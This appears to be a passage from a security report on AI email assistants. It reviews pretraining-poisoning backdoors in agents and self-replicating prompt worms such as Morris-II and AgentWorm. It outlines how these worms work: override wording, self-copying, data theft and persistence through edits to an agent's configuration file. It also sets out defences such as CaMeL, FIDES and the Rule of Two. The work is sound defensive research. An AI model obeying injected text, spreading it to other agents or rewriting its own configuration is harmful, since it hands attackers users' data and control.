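**Someone calling a large provider's model** cannot inspect its weights, but does not have to trust a stranger's upload either. A trojan would have to come from an insider or from poisoned text in the web data used for the model's initial training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that such poisoning can work. They poisoned 0.1% of the initial training data for models of up to four billion parameters, then trained the models into agents using clean data. When the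 trigger was an ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name, the largest model ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the triggered prompts. The figure was 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of symbols.

Attacks succeeded more often on larger models, which is a reason for concern about commercial models. But commercial models are far larger than those studied, and an attacker would need ten billion tokens of poisoned text to make up 0.1% of a ten-trillion-token collection. Hu and colleagues still saw some attacks succeed when one part in 200,000 was poisoned. For a company in this position, hostile email is a more pressing danger than trojans, and monitoring tool calls helps against both.

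Anyone running an open-weights model should download the weights from the original developer and check the developer's digital signature if there is one. A signature shows who released the file and whether it has changed since, but not that the model is safe. Many people instead run a compressed copy made by somebody else, and Pallakonda and colleagues point out that whoever makes the copy could add a trojan. If a model is described as a modified version of another, the user can compare their weights, since a few large changes among otherwise similar weights would be suspicious. Testers using a mailbox of invented data should vary the date, the senders and the subjects, and compare every tool call with the request.

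**Someone installing an unknown adapter** faces the greatest risk of the three. Almost anyone can make and publish one, and good benchmark scores don't show whether it has a hidden trigger. A tester can run the same requests with the adapter on and off and look for extra tool calls, but this works only if the tests include the trigger. Until there is a more reliable check, a company should not give a model with such an adapter access to a real mailbox. The company could instead train its own adapter on examples it has reviewed, or do without one.

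## Estimating whether a compromise can spread to other models

A compromised assistant can send text to other people and software, and some of that text will reach other language models. If one of those models follows the instructions in it, the attacker gains control of a second assistant without sending a second email. The spread continues by itself only if the text is a self-replicating prompt, which is injected text that makes a model copy it into output that other models will read. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated such a prompt in 2023 but did not measure how far it would spread.

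### Four routes to a second model

A compromise can reach a second model through email, shared files, delegated tasks or shared credentials, each of which relies on a different kind of trust.

**Mail read by another person's assistant.** The employee's assistant sends the supplier a message containing hostile text, and the supplier's assistant reads it. The message comes from a real account that has written before. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the recipient can't tell such a message from a legitimate one. The supplier's model should still treat the text as data, as it would any email. Delivery is easier for the attacker, but the attack still requires the model to mistake the text for an instruction.

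**Shared documents or memory** can carry injected text from one assistant to another. The first assistant saves the text in a note or customer record, and a colleague's assistant retrieves it weeks later. Companies usually trust their own files more than incoming mail, so they may not check the text again. The file may also name the employee as its author, with no sign that a stranger wrote the text. Some software loads certain files straight into the system prompt, where they have the highest authority.

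**Tasks passed between models.** The employee's assistant asks the second company model to change a delivery date. The second model may well receive this request labelled as a user message, since the assistant is its user. An instruction that had no authority in a stranger's email can therefore gain a user's authority when the first model repeats it. A company can reduce this risk by passing requests to the second model as fixed fields, such as an order number and a date, instead of free text.

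**Shared credentials.** If two assistants use the same service account, the mail provider accepts the same token from both. A compromised first assistant may therefore be able to open the second one's mailbox or change the files it relies on, even if the second model never reads the injected instructions. Brodt and colleagues list a related attack, IdentityMesh, in which instructions in a GitHub issue made Perplexity's Comet browser assistant take data from Gmail and send phishing messages. The compromise crossed between services without a second model because one assistant could act in both.

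A company can find the first three routes by checking which models will read the output of each tool that writes or sends something. To find the fourth, it needs a list of every application that uses each token.

### The Morris-II email experiments

In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) measured how well a self-replicating prompt, which they called Morris-II after the 1988 Morris worm, could spread by email. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another, often without anyone's help. They tested an assistant they had written, because testing a real product might have released a worm.

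The prompt has three parts: wording that makes the model ignore its rules, an instruction to copy the prompt into the output, and a harmful task. In the main tests, the task was to list private information from the user's other emails. A model that follows the prompt writes an ordinary reply, then adds the copied prompt and the private information. The recipient's assistant stores this reply, and the process can repeat.

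The test assistant used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to choose which emails to show the model. In this method, software converts each stored email into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When the user asks for a draft, the software compares the request with the stored emails and adds the most similar ones to the prompt.

Cohen and colleagues built their mailboxes from a public archive of emails from the energy company Enron. They took 50 sent and 50 received messages from each of 20 randomly chosen employees, 2,000 in total, then added the hostile email to every mailbox. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote 1,000 replies, expanded 1,000 short drafts and wrote 1,000 new emails from a subject line.

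#### How retrieval decides the spread

How often the software retrieved the hostile email depended heavily on the harmless text at the start of the email. The rate was 77.1% when that text was the opening paragraph of Wikipedia's article on Enron, and 19.5% when it was a general greeting. In this test, the software retrieved 70% of the mailbox for every request, which would be unrealistic for a mailbox of any size. The method of converting emails into numbers also mattered. When the software retrieved 60% of the mailbox, the hostile email was included 57.1% of the time with Google's method and 19.9% of the time with a small open one.

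In the study's best-known result, each prompt contained 20 emails, and the whole attack succeeded about 20% of the time when the assistant wrote replies or expanded drafts. Success meant that the software retrieved the hostile email and the model both copied it exactly and leaked private data. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the worm would reach a new assistant about once in every five emails. The attack succeeded less often when the assistant wrote new emails from a subject line, because the subjects did not mention Enron.

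The one-in-five figure depends heavily on mailbox size. Each mailbox held about 100 emails, so an email chosen at random would have been among the 20 in the prompt about a fifth of the time. In a mailbox of 10,000, that would fall to 0.2%. An attacker may do better than chance, as Aim's researchers did with EchoLeak, and an assistant that summarises the day's mail does not select emails by similarity. Applying the figure to a different assistant therefore requires checking how that assistant selects mail.

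In another respect, the figure may be too low, because the researchers counted only word-for-word copies and a slightly altered copy might have worked just as well.

#### Twenty steps, with models from 2024

Cohen and colleagues passed the hostile prompt along chains of 20 employees, in 50 random orders, to test whether it would survive repeated copying. They put the email containing it in the model's input at every step, so they did not test retrieval. Gemini 1.5 Flash copied the prompt and leaked data more than 90% of the time up to the 11th step. The rate then fell to between 40% and 80%, depending on how many other emails were in the input.

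The researchers repeated the test with ten emails in the prompt on four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed at around 100% throughout, while Gemini 1.5 Pro had fallen to 64% by the 20th step. The results show that a prompt can be copied repeatedly without becoming less effective. However, all four models date from 2024 and their makers have replaced them several times since, so the results don't show how often a current model would obey such a prompt.

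Morris-II was also less dangerous than its name suggests. The model could not choose recipients, so the prompt travelled only in messages the user was sending anyway. The private details went to the user's correspondents, which might embarrass the user but would not give the attacker the data. Some of the details were wrong. When the researchers asked only for email addresses, 26% of those the model listed did not appear in the ten emails it had read.

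A user who read the draft would see the added text. The researchers note that an attacker could hide the copied instructions, but the leaked details would still be visible. The employee's assistant is more exposed in both respects if it works without approval, because it can then look up contacts, choose a recipient and send a message that nobody has read.

*Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025), a later version of the study that calls the attack RAGworm, reports that each compromised assistant compromised 20 others within one to three days. This is much faster than a result of one in five might suggest, but the speed depends on how much mail the test users exchanged.

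Cohen and colleagues also built a detector for copied prompts. It compares the model's output with each email in the prompt and warns the user if too much of the wording matches. In the main test, it caught every copy and wrongly flagged 1.5% of ordinary emails. It was less accurate on Hillary Clinton's published emails. The researchers did not test it against an attacker who knew how it worked. Such an attacker could try a prompt that still works after a model rewords it, or spread a link to the prompt instead of its text.

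### Spread between agents that exchange messages

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) studied cooperating agents running on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, both now old models. In some tests, the agents passed tasks to one another. In others, they lived in simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents, where they talked and stored memories. A score helped determine which memories an agent retrieved, and the infection died out unless the hostile text also manipulated that score. As with Morris-II, a prompt could spread only if a model retrieved it.

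Lee and Tiwari tried labelling each message to show that it came from another agent. This helped little by itself, which fits later evidence that models often ignore role labels. Combined with a second technique, which marks outside text so the model can distinguish it from instructions, labelling stopped every attack they tested. They did not show that the combination would stop an attacker who had prepared for both techniques.

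#### AgentWorm

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, attacked OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that had more than 40,000 active copies in April 2026. They ran unmodified copies in an isolated network where the agents met in shared chat channels.

In this attack, an attacker sends a message that gets an agent to add instructions to its own configuration file. OpenClaw loads that file into the system prompt at the start of every session, so the attacker's instructions have the same authority as the owner's. They direct the agent to carry out a harmful action each time a session starts and to tell other agents it communicates with to make the same change.

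The researchers ran 2,250 trials with five models, none of them from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A trial counted as a success only if the instructions stayed in the file, the harmful step ran after a restart and the agent passed the attack on. The success rate was 63% overall and ranged from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with Minimax-M2.5. Using Minimax-M2.5, they also started chains of infection and followed each for up to five steps.

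| What one agent sent the next | Success rate across five models | Average length of chain |
|---|---|---|
| A link to a web page | 51% | 4.1 steps |
| A recommendation for a malicious skill | 82% | 4.8 steps |
| The instructions themselves | 55% | 3.0 steps |

Links and skills spread further because their content stayed the same at every step. When agents had to write out the instructions themselves, each model reworded them slightly. An order from a coordinator might become a suggestion from a colleague, which later agents were less likely to follow.

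Agents that refused the first attempt sometimes complied with a later one. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the attack's success rate rose from 54% on the first attempt to 78% within three attempts. Once the instructions were in the file, no agent removed them in any of 90 trials with five restarts each.

Restricting the commands an agent could run stopped the harmful step, but 70% of the agents still passed the attack on. An agent protected this way might therefore show no sign of damage while it infects others. OpenClaw's sandbox did stop the attack. It runs the agent's tools in a temporary container and discards any file changes when the session ends. None of the 82 readable configuration files the researchers found on GitHub had the sandbox switched on, though those files may not be typical, since most owners don't publish theirs.

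An assistant that only handles mail may have no configuration file it can edit, but a saved memory, like the ones ERNW planted in Shortwave, could carry an attack in the same way.

#### Crossing from one kind of software to another

AgentWorm's main tests used copies of the same software, but *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) tested three open-source agent frameworks. It did not name them because their makers were still dealing with the flaws. The agents communicated through services such as Slack and Telegram. After one hostile message, the attack infected chains of three agents within each framework and another chain that crossed between frameworks. Nobody had to act after the first message or adapt the attack for each framework.

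The hostile text reached a file of pending tasks, which the software showed to the model on a schedule. Zha and Wang found 31 files or stores that could carry an attack like this. The software loaded 26 of them into a user message and five into the system prompt. Models were more likely to follow text in the user message, a pattern that Laddha and colleagues also saw in harmless tests with tools and files.

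GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash followed the attack's instructions in every test. But both are small, older models, and Zha and Wang left many of the detailed measurements for a later version of the paper. The study is therefore better evidence that an attack can cross between products than of how often that would happen.

One of its tests is relevant to the risk that a stranger could reach the customer database through the second company model. In the test, an infected agent could handle only files and messages, but it sent hostile text to another agent that could run programs and use the network. The second agent followed the instructions in the text, using its own wider permissions.

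#### A defence that tracks where text has been

Switching off a single permission gave only partial protection. Without messaging, the hostile text could not spread but stayed in the infected agent. Without permission to write files, it did not persist but could still spread.

Zha and Wang instead propose a defence called RTW-A, which interrupts a sequence of three events: software saves outside text in a file, a model later reads the file, and the model then takes a risky action. RTW-A labels outside text as tainted, along with everything a model writes after reading it. The software blocks any model that can still take risky actions from reading a tainted file. If a model has to read outside text directly, as an email assistant does, the software removes the model's ability to take those actions. Separate rules protect configuration files and control what can be saved to memory.

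RTW-A blocked every attack the researchers had demonstrated, though they tested it on only one of the three frameworks. They also proved that no attack can complete the three-part sequence if the software detects every time a model reads a file, never loses a label, and treats everything a model writes after reading outside text as tainted. A single unmonitored tool could violate the first condition.

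The rule is difficult to apply to an email assistant because sending a message is one of the risky actions. Under a strict version, the employee's assistant could not reply to the supplier's email after reading it unless something outside the model first cleared the text. Zha and Wang report that their agents could still do ordinary work, but give no figures for how often the defence would interrupt someone answering mail.

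### Working out whether the spread will grow

A simple calculation can help a company see which conditions matter most:

*New infections per compromised assistant = recipients × share with a mail-reading assistant × chance the message is retrieved × chance it is obeyed × chance it is sent without approval*

Each chance assumes that the earlier conditions have been met, and the last one covers both messages that need no approval and messages that somebody wrongly approves. If the result is above 1, each compromised assistant compromises more than one other on average, and the number of infections grows. If it is below 1, the spread eventually dies out.

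Suppose a compromised assistant emails 50 people, 40% of whom have an assistant that reads their mail. Those assistants retrieve the message 20% of the time, and when they do, the models follow its instructions 60% of the time. Sending requires no approval, so the last factor is 1. Each compromised assistant would then compromise an average of 50 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.6 × 1 = 2.4 others. At that rate, one initial compromise would lead to about 80 new ones in the fifth round alone. If an approval step stopped 90% of the messages, the average would fall to 0.24, and each initial compromise would lead to only about 0.3 further ones in total.

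These numbers are invented to show how the calculation works. The table changes one of them at a time.

| Change to the example | New infections per compromised assistant |
|---|---|
| No change | 2.4 |
| Approval stops 90% of messages | 0.24 |
| Approval stops 13.6% of messages | 2.07 |
| The assistant can write to only 10 people | 0.48 |
| Every recipient has a mail-reading assistant | 6 |
| Every assistant reads all new mail | 12 |
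| Models obey the message 1% of the time | 0.04 |

The 13.6% figure is the share of testers who refused a dangerous command in the Anthropic study that Willison reported. If employees checked their mail no more carefully, approval would barely slow the spread. In this example, approval has to stop more than 58% of the messages to bring the result below 1. A limit of ten recipients would also be enough here, and it does not depend on anyone's attention.

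Morris-II's one-in-five result already includes both retrieval and obedience, so it could replace those two factors together in the formula. Using it for only one of them would count the other twice.

#### Where real networks differ

The formula assumes that each recipient's assistant has the same, independent chance of obeying the prompt. But most employees in a company may use the same assistant with the same model and settings, so a prompt will probably work on nearly all of them or on none. A 60% chance of obedience could therefore mean a 60% chance of a very large outbreak, rather than a steady spread through six in ten mailboxes.

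People also differ in how many others they write to. One compromised assistant with access to a company-wide mailing list could reach more people than dozens of ordinary ones. But colleagues share many contacts, so after a few rounds much of the hostile mail would go to assistants the attack had already reached, and growth would slow.

The chance of spread can also fall over time, because new mail may push an old message out of the retrieved set, models may reword the prompt until it fails, and somebody may notice and warn the others. Repeated messages can raise it, as happened in the second and third attempts on DeepSeek-V3.2.

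Zhang and colleagues made a similar estimate for AgentWorm. They assumed that each infected agent meets five others per round and multiplied this by the success rate for each model, which gave 2.0 for Kimi-K2.5 and 4.2 for Minimax-M2.5. They then projected the spread through 40,000 agents. If owners cleaned up 5% of infections per round, the infected share levelled off at 95% or more. If they cleaned up half, it levelled off at 37% to 58%, depending on the model.

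The number of agents met per round was an assumption, and the success rates came from quiet test channels. Zhang and colleagues expect a real attack to spread more slowly, because busy channels contain many other messages, people might notice the strange requests, and some owners change the default settings.

Small errors multiply in any such estimate. Halving each of the first four numbers in the email example reduces the result from 2.4 to 0.15. Few companies will know those numbers to within a factor of two, so the calculation is more useful for comparing safeguards than for forecasting an outbreak.

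### How many attacks have reached this stage

Brodt and colleagues examined 36 prominent studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. They call prompts that behave like malicious software "promptware", and divide an attack into seven stages: entering the model's context, overcoming its safety training, exploring what the model can reach, persisting, receiving new commands, spreading, and causing the final harm. An attack can skip stages, and none of the 36 included more than five stages.

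Eleven of the 36 cases reached the spreading stage, which the paper calls lateral movement. None of the three cases from 2023 did, compared with three of the 12 from 2024 and eight of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026. These counts don't show how likely an attack is to spread, because the researchers chose well-known cases, many of which were demonstrations.

The paper also defines spreading broadly. In four of the 11 cases, including the calendar attacks on Google's assistants, an assistant misused its permissions to reach other tools or applications, without involving a second person's model. The paper labels only two cases "self-replication", Morris-II and ZombieAgent, an attack on ChatGPT that began with an email or file. At least two others, Prompt Infection and AgentHopper, also spread between agents, but AgentHopper, an attack on coding assistants, travelled through code repositories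 instead of email.

None of these studies reports a confirmed outbreak of a self-spreading email prompt. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, from August 2026, describes Morris-II as proof that such a worm is feasible, not as one observed on public email systems. AgentWorm and the attacks by Zha and Wang likewise stayed in test networks. A small outbreak could have escaped notice, especially if it reached only a few assistants before dying out.

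Reports of "AI worms" can also refer to programs that use a language model to find and exploit weaknesses in each new computer, so the victim does not need to have an AI assistant. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes one such program.

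## Choosing limits that hold when the model is fooled

A cap on how many people an assistant can write to slows an attack even if the model obeys every hostile instruction it reads, whereas training the model to ignore such instructions helps only when the training works. A company protecting the employee's assistant should therefore check whether each defence makes the model less likely to obey hostile text or limits what the model can do once it has obeyed.

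### Making the model less likely to obey

Developers train models to follow the order of authority described earlier, in which text from a tool ranks below the user's request. *PIShield* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes two research methods that go further. StruQ separates instructions from data in the prompt and fine-tunes the model to recognise the separation. SecAlign gives the model a wanted and an unwanted response to the same prompt and trains it to prefer the wanted one. Both change the model's weights, so a company that rents a commercial model usually depends on its supplier for such training.

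Marking untrusted text takes fewer resources than training and works with any model. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions. Spotlighting marks or encodes outside text to make its origin clearer to the model, and sandwich prompting repeats the user's task after the outside text. Like training, both rely on the model's learned behaviour, and neither guarantees protection.

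A detector is meant to flag hostile text before the assistant acts on it. PIShield runs the text through a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, and records that model's internal activity at the last token. A simple classifier, trained on 10,000 clean texts and 10,000 with an inserted instruction, then uses this activity to decide whether the text contains an injection. On average, PIShield wrongly flagged 0.5% of clean texts and missed 1.4% of attacks. Other detectors did well on only one of these measures. PIGuard wrongly flagged 0.7% of clean texts but missed 70% of attacks, while Meta's PromptGuard missed 9% of attacks but wrongly flagged 40% of clean texts.

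Those rates may not hold for a mailbox. The clean texts came from general collections of questions, passages and stories. PIShield detects instructions in text, and many legitimate business emails contain them.

An attacker can also keep trying until a message gets through. This is why Willison (2025) argues in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that "in application security 99% is a failing grade". Detectors and training are still worth having, because they reduce how many attacks the remaining controls must stop. But *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a large test in which all 13 leading models obeyed injected instructions at least occasionally, so a company should not depend on detectors and training to protect its mailbox.

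### Planning without reading the mail

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, starts from the assumption that hostile text can fool any model that reads it. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal for an assistant with two models, one that plans and one that reads untrusted text.

Suppose the employee asks the assistant to summarise today's mail and tell the supplier that Thursday is fine. CaMeL would handle this in five steps:

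1. The planning model receives the employee's request and the tool descriptions, but no mail. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches today's messages, has them summarised, finds the supplier's thread, has a reply drafted and sends it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It calls Gmail and stores the messages in variables that the planning model never sees.
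3. When the program needs something read or written, the interpreter gives the relevant messages to the reading model. This model has no tools and can only return text or a value, such as a date.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities. A value made from other values inherits their labels, so the draft reply carries those of the supplier's message.
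5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that somebody wrote in advance. The policy for sending might require a trusted recipient who may read everything in the draft. If the check fails, the interpreter blocks the call or asks the employee.

Suppose one of today's messages tells the assistant to find a contract and request a web address containing the contract's price. The reading model may try to follow the instruction, but it has no tools. The program contains no web request, and the planning model never receives the message that might cause it to add one. The attacker can still change what the reading model returns, such as the summary.

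Willison's original design had no labels, and he credits the CaMeL paper with finding the resulting flaw. In the paper's example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and says Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The reading model has to extract the address, so hostile text in the notes can replace it with the attacker's. The plan stays the same, but the document goes to the wrong person. Labels would mark the address as coming from an untrusted file, so the interpreter could stop the message or ask the user.

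Labels also protect the text of a message. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes an assistant without labels, in which an injection makes the reading model quote private notes in a reply that was already part of the plan. The employee's assistant could leak another customer's email in this way if the reading model saw the whole day's mail while drafting. With labels, the draft would inherit the restrictions of every message the model had seen, and the policy could block it from being sent to the supplier.

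Hostile text can still influence which part of the program runs. If the planner writes "if the supplier has cancelled, tell the warehouse", a false cancellation notice triggers the message to the warehouse. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, call this branch steering. In one of their attacks, a fake cookie notice led an assistant that operates a web browser to click through to the attacker's site. The assistant was following its plan, which told it to deal with cookie notices.

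Label tracking can also miss information revealed by code that does not run. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives an example in which private data determines whether part of a program runs. If that part is skipped, CaMeL never labels the value that the skipped code would have changed, so anyone who later sees the unchanged value can infer something about the private data. In a mail assistant, this might reveal whether an order exists, but stealing the text of a contract this way would be slow.

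### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

*SecureClaw* (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo, the test environment with simulated office tools. None of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, the competing system that the paper proposes, completed 59. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL to their set-up, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) helps to explain the loss. It reports tests of CaMeL on 21 tasks in the messaging service Slack, using four recent models (Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4). Depending on the model, CaMeL completed four to six tasks with policies on and 13 to 17 with them off. Most of the loss therefore came from rules that blocked actions the user wanted, not from hiding outside text from the planner. CaMeL's strict mode, which labels a value according to the decisions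 that led to it, made almost no further difference.

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured how much the separation lowers the success rate when no policies are applied. They used 112 tasks about industrial equipment, in which one agent assigned work to four others. CaMeL lowered the rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One difficulty is that the planner has to write code for data it has not seen. The researchers had to add a description of each tool's output format, which a company would need to do once for every tool it connects.

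A single figure for CaMeL's performance penalty therefore means little without the policies and model behind it. A company could reduce the penalty by writing policies for the few actions its assistant performs, but somebody would have to maintain them. The CaMeL paper lists this burden as a limitation, and Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, is nervous about any system that requires ordinary users to think about security policies.

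### Handing work to the second model

CaMeL's protection can fail when the employee's assistant passes a task to a second company model, even if both models use CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents running on GPT-5.2. The first assigned the work, the second searched a database of job applicants, and the third sent messages. A user asked the agents to summarise the applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack.

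The database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents followed their plans because their planners never received the database's contents. But the first agent's program inserted the summary into its request to the third agent, whose planner treated the whole request as coming from its user and added a step to email the attacker.

The fix is to pass instructions and data separately. In multi-CaMeL, the researchers' version, the second agent's planner receives only the instruction, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains a tool's output. The data travels in labelled variables that the planner cannot read. For the supplier's delivery, the planner would receive "change the delivery date of the order provided", and the order number and date would be passed as data.

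| Defence | Average attack success rate across five models |
|---|---|
| No CaMeL | 12.9% |
| CaMeL on each agent | 0.2% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% |

All the attacks that succeeded against separately protected agents crossed between agents in this way. Multi-CaMeL lowered task success by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point with the two strongest models. The average of 12.9% covers a wide range, from 36.1% for GPT-4.1 to zero for GPT-5.5. The researchers caution that GPT-5.5 might still fail against attacks designed specifically for it.

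### FIDES and limited answers

Microsoft's FIDES is more flexible than CaMeL because it does not need a full plan in advance. Its planner chooses one step at a time, as an ordinary assistant does (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*). FIDES labels all data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. When a tool returns untrusted text, the planner sees only a variable name, and it can ask a model without tools to process the contents.

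Sometimes the planner needs to know what an email contains before choosing the next step. Suppose the employee asks for a calendar entry if any of the last three messages requests a meeting. The planner can ask the reading model for a yes or no and see only that answer, which is too short to carry an attacker's instruction. It can instead open the full email, but the software then treats its later decisions as influenced by untrusted text and blocks sensitive tools.

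The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo using GPT-4o, an older model. Without policies, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 succeeded against FIDES. With policies on, none succeeded against either. Hiding untrusted text let the assistant complete more work under those policies.

| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies | Tasks in which the right steps depend on what the agent reads |
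|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work, including email | 75% | 37% | 59% | 5% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% | 10% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% | 44% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% | 43% |

The first three columns of figures show the share of tasks completed when there was no attack. FIDES did worse on travel because the policies allowed most of the travel tools anyway, and GPT-4o sometimes mishandled the variables. Many banking tasks required the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policies are meant to prevent. The tested version also did not restrict the reading model to answers such as yes or no, so the results may understate what the full design can do.

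### Six general designs

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) states that once an assistant has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. This principle covers both CaMeL and FIDES. The paper describes six ways to apply it, each of which lets the assistant do less than a general assistant could.

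| Design | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing, if it is in the results |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads outside data | Change the details of a call, such as an email's text |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Cause the assistant to misjudge that document |
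| Dual LLM | The planner handles outside text only by reference | Change what the reading model writes |
| Code then execute | The planner writes a program, as in CaMeL | Change the values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Affect the action chosen while the request was still there |

For an email and calendar assistant, the paper considers plan-then-execute, dual LLM and code-then-execute. It predicts that they should make the assistant only slightly less useful in most cases, because the steps of an email task should rarely depend on what a stranger has written. The low figure for office work in the FIDES tests supports this, although the measured losses were larger than that figure suggests. GPT-4o often failed at tasks the design permitted.

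### What suppliers had adopted by 2026

Microsoft has gone furthest towards putting these ideas into products. Its *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced FIDES in May as an experimental part of Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building assistants. The toolkit includes an example that protects an email assistant. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* adds that GitHub's MCP server can now label the data it returns, and that GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding assistant, can enforce some policies based on those labels if the user turns on an experimental setting.

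Developers would still have to build a mail assistant from these components. Microsoft warns that Agent Framework treats data from any unlabelled tool as trusted and public. A company that connected a mail tool and forgot to label it would therefore get no protection from hostile email. Once untrusted text enters the planner's context, the restrictions last for the rest of the session unless the developer removes that text.

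*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) extends CaMeL by checking the planner's program before any tool runs. It searches the possible paths through the program for one that breaks a rule, such as sending a message to an untrusted recipient. If it finds one, it describes the problem to the planner, which can write a new program. This can keep an assistant from getting partway through a task before a policy stops it. The method treats loops cautiously, so it may reject some safe programs.

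### Controls that any company can use

A company that buys a ready-made assistant may have no access to its planner, but it can usually control the assistant's permissions and tools. The controls below are listed in a sensible order to adopt them.

Narrow permission scopes come first because they still limit what someone can do with a stolen token. But permission to send mail covers every recipient and every message, so the software also has to check each action. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the general point that a valid credential does not establish which specific actions someone has authorised.

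If the assistant saves drafts instead of sending them, the employee decides whether to send each one. An attacker can still alter a draft, and Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues point out that an injection could hide private data in it using invisible characters. The application should remove these characters and show every recipient, including those in the CC and BCC fields.

With a recipient allow-list, software outside the model checks each recipient's address against a list of approved ones. The model must not be able to edit the list, and the company should not fill it automatically from incoming mail, or strangers could add themselves by writing first. The list stops a message to the attacker's own address, but not a harmful message to someone on the list, such as a note asking a colleague to ignore a security alert.

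Blocking outbound links closes the other main route for stolen data. The simplest method is to remove the web-fetching tool and prevent the assistant's answers and drafts from loading outside images. If the assistant needs the web, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) suggests permitting only addresses that come from trusted sources, not ones the model constructs. EchoLeak and the attack on Superhuman both got data out through approved sites, so the list of approved sites should be short and exclude any site that forwards requests or accepts forms from the public.

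A company can also use separate assistants for mail from strangers and mail from known contacts. The first cannot send anything or search old mail, while the second has more tools. *Agentic AI and Security* recommends splitting work into stages like this, with a person reading what passes from one to the next. If the first assistant's summary goes straight to the second as free text, it can carry an injection. The division also fails if an attacker takes over a known contact's account.

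#### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's rule helps a company check whether such a combination leaves a dangerous gap. Until somebody can reliably detect and refuse injections, an assistant working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrusted input.
- **B:** it has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside.

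Meta applies the rule to an email assistant in three ways. An assistant with B and C may read mail only from trusted senders. One with A and C must work without private data, for example in a test environment. One with A and B may read everything, but may send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Only the third would suit the employee, who needs to receive mail from strangers and search the real mailbox.

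An assistant may also switch combinations during a session if the switch blocks the attacker's path. For example, it could research a topic on the web, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

Meta says that following the rule is not enough. It does not prevent misinformation in an answer, mistakes by the assistant, or an employee approving a warning without reading it.

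### How far to rely on human approval

There are few good measurements of how often people approve without reading. The closest is the Anthropic study mentioned earlier, in which only 13.6% of testers refused a dangerous command. But it counted wrong approvals, so it does not distinguish testers who did not read the command from those who read it and misunderstood it.

Expertise does not remove the problem. Willison mentions that the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing message while tired from jet lag. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues consider it fairly easy to review an email on a desktop computer but much harder through a voice assistant, where the employee may hear only part of the message.

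People may notice approval requests more if an assistant makes fewer of them. Microsoft argues that requiring approval for every important action scales poorly and wears down people's attention, though it gives no figures. It proposes using labels so that the assistant asks only when something unusual is about to happen. In its example, Alex asks an assistant to deal with unanswered mail. Priya has sent Alex the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who is not allowed to see them yet, has asked about them. Once the assistant has read both messages, its replies carry a label limiting them to people allowed to read both, which means only Alex. It therefore cannot reply to Marco without asking Alex. If Priya had copied Marco on her message, the assistant could reply to him without asking.

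The approval screen should show the actual tool call, with the full recipient list and message text, instead of the model's description, because a misled model could describe the message falsely.

### What these limits do not catch

A permitted action can carry harmful content. Suppose a hostile email makes the reading model add new bank details to the reply to the supplier. The supplier is a trusted recipient and the message contains no private data, so it passes both checks. The company could also require the text to be trusted, but that would block every reply based on someone's email. For payment details, a safer rule is to confirm every change by phone, using a number the company already has.

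Labels also can't correct a false summary, because they record only that it came from untrusted mail. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that tells the reading model to produce an empty summary. The map-reduce design would help. If the assistant summarises each message separately and links to the original, a hostile email can distort its own entry but cannot hide the others, though the employee could still believe the distorted entry.

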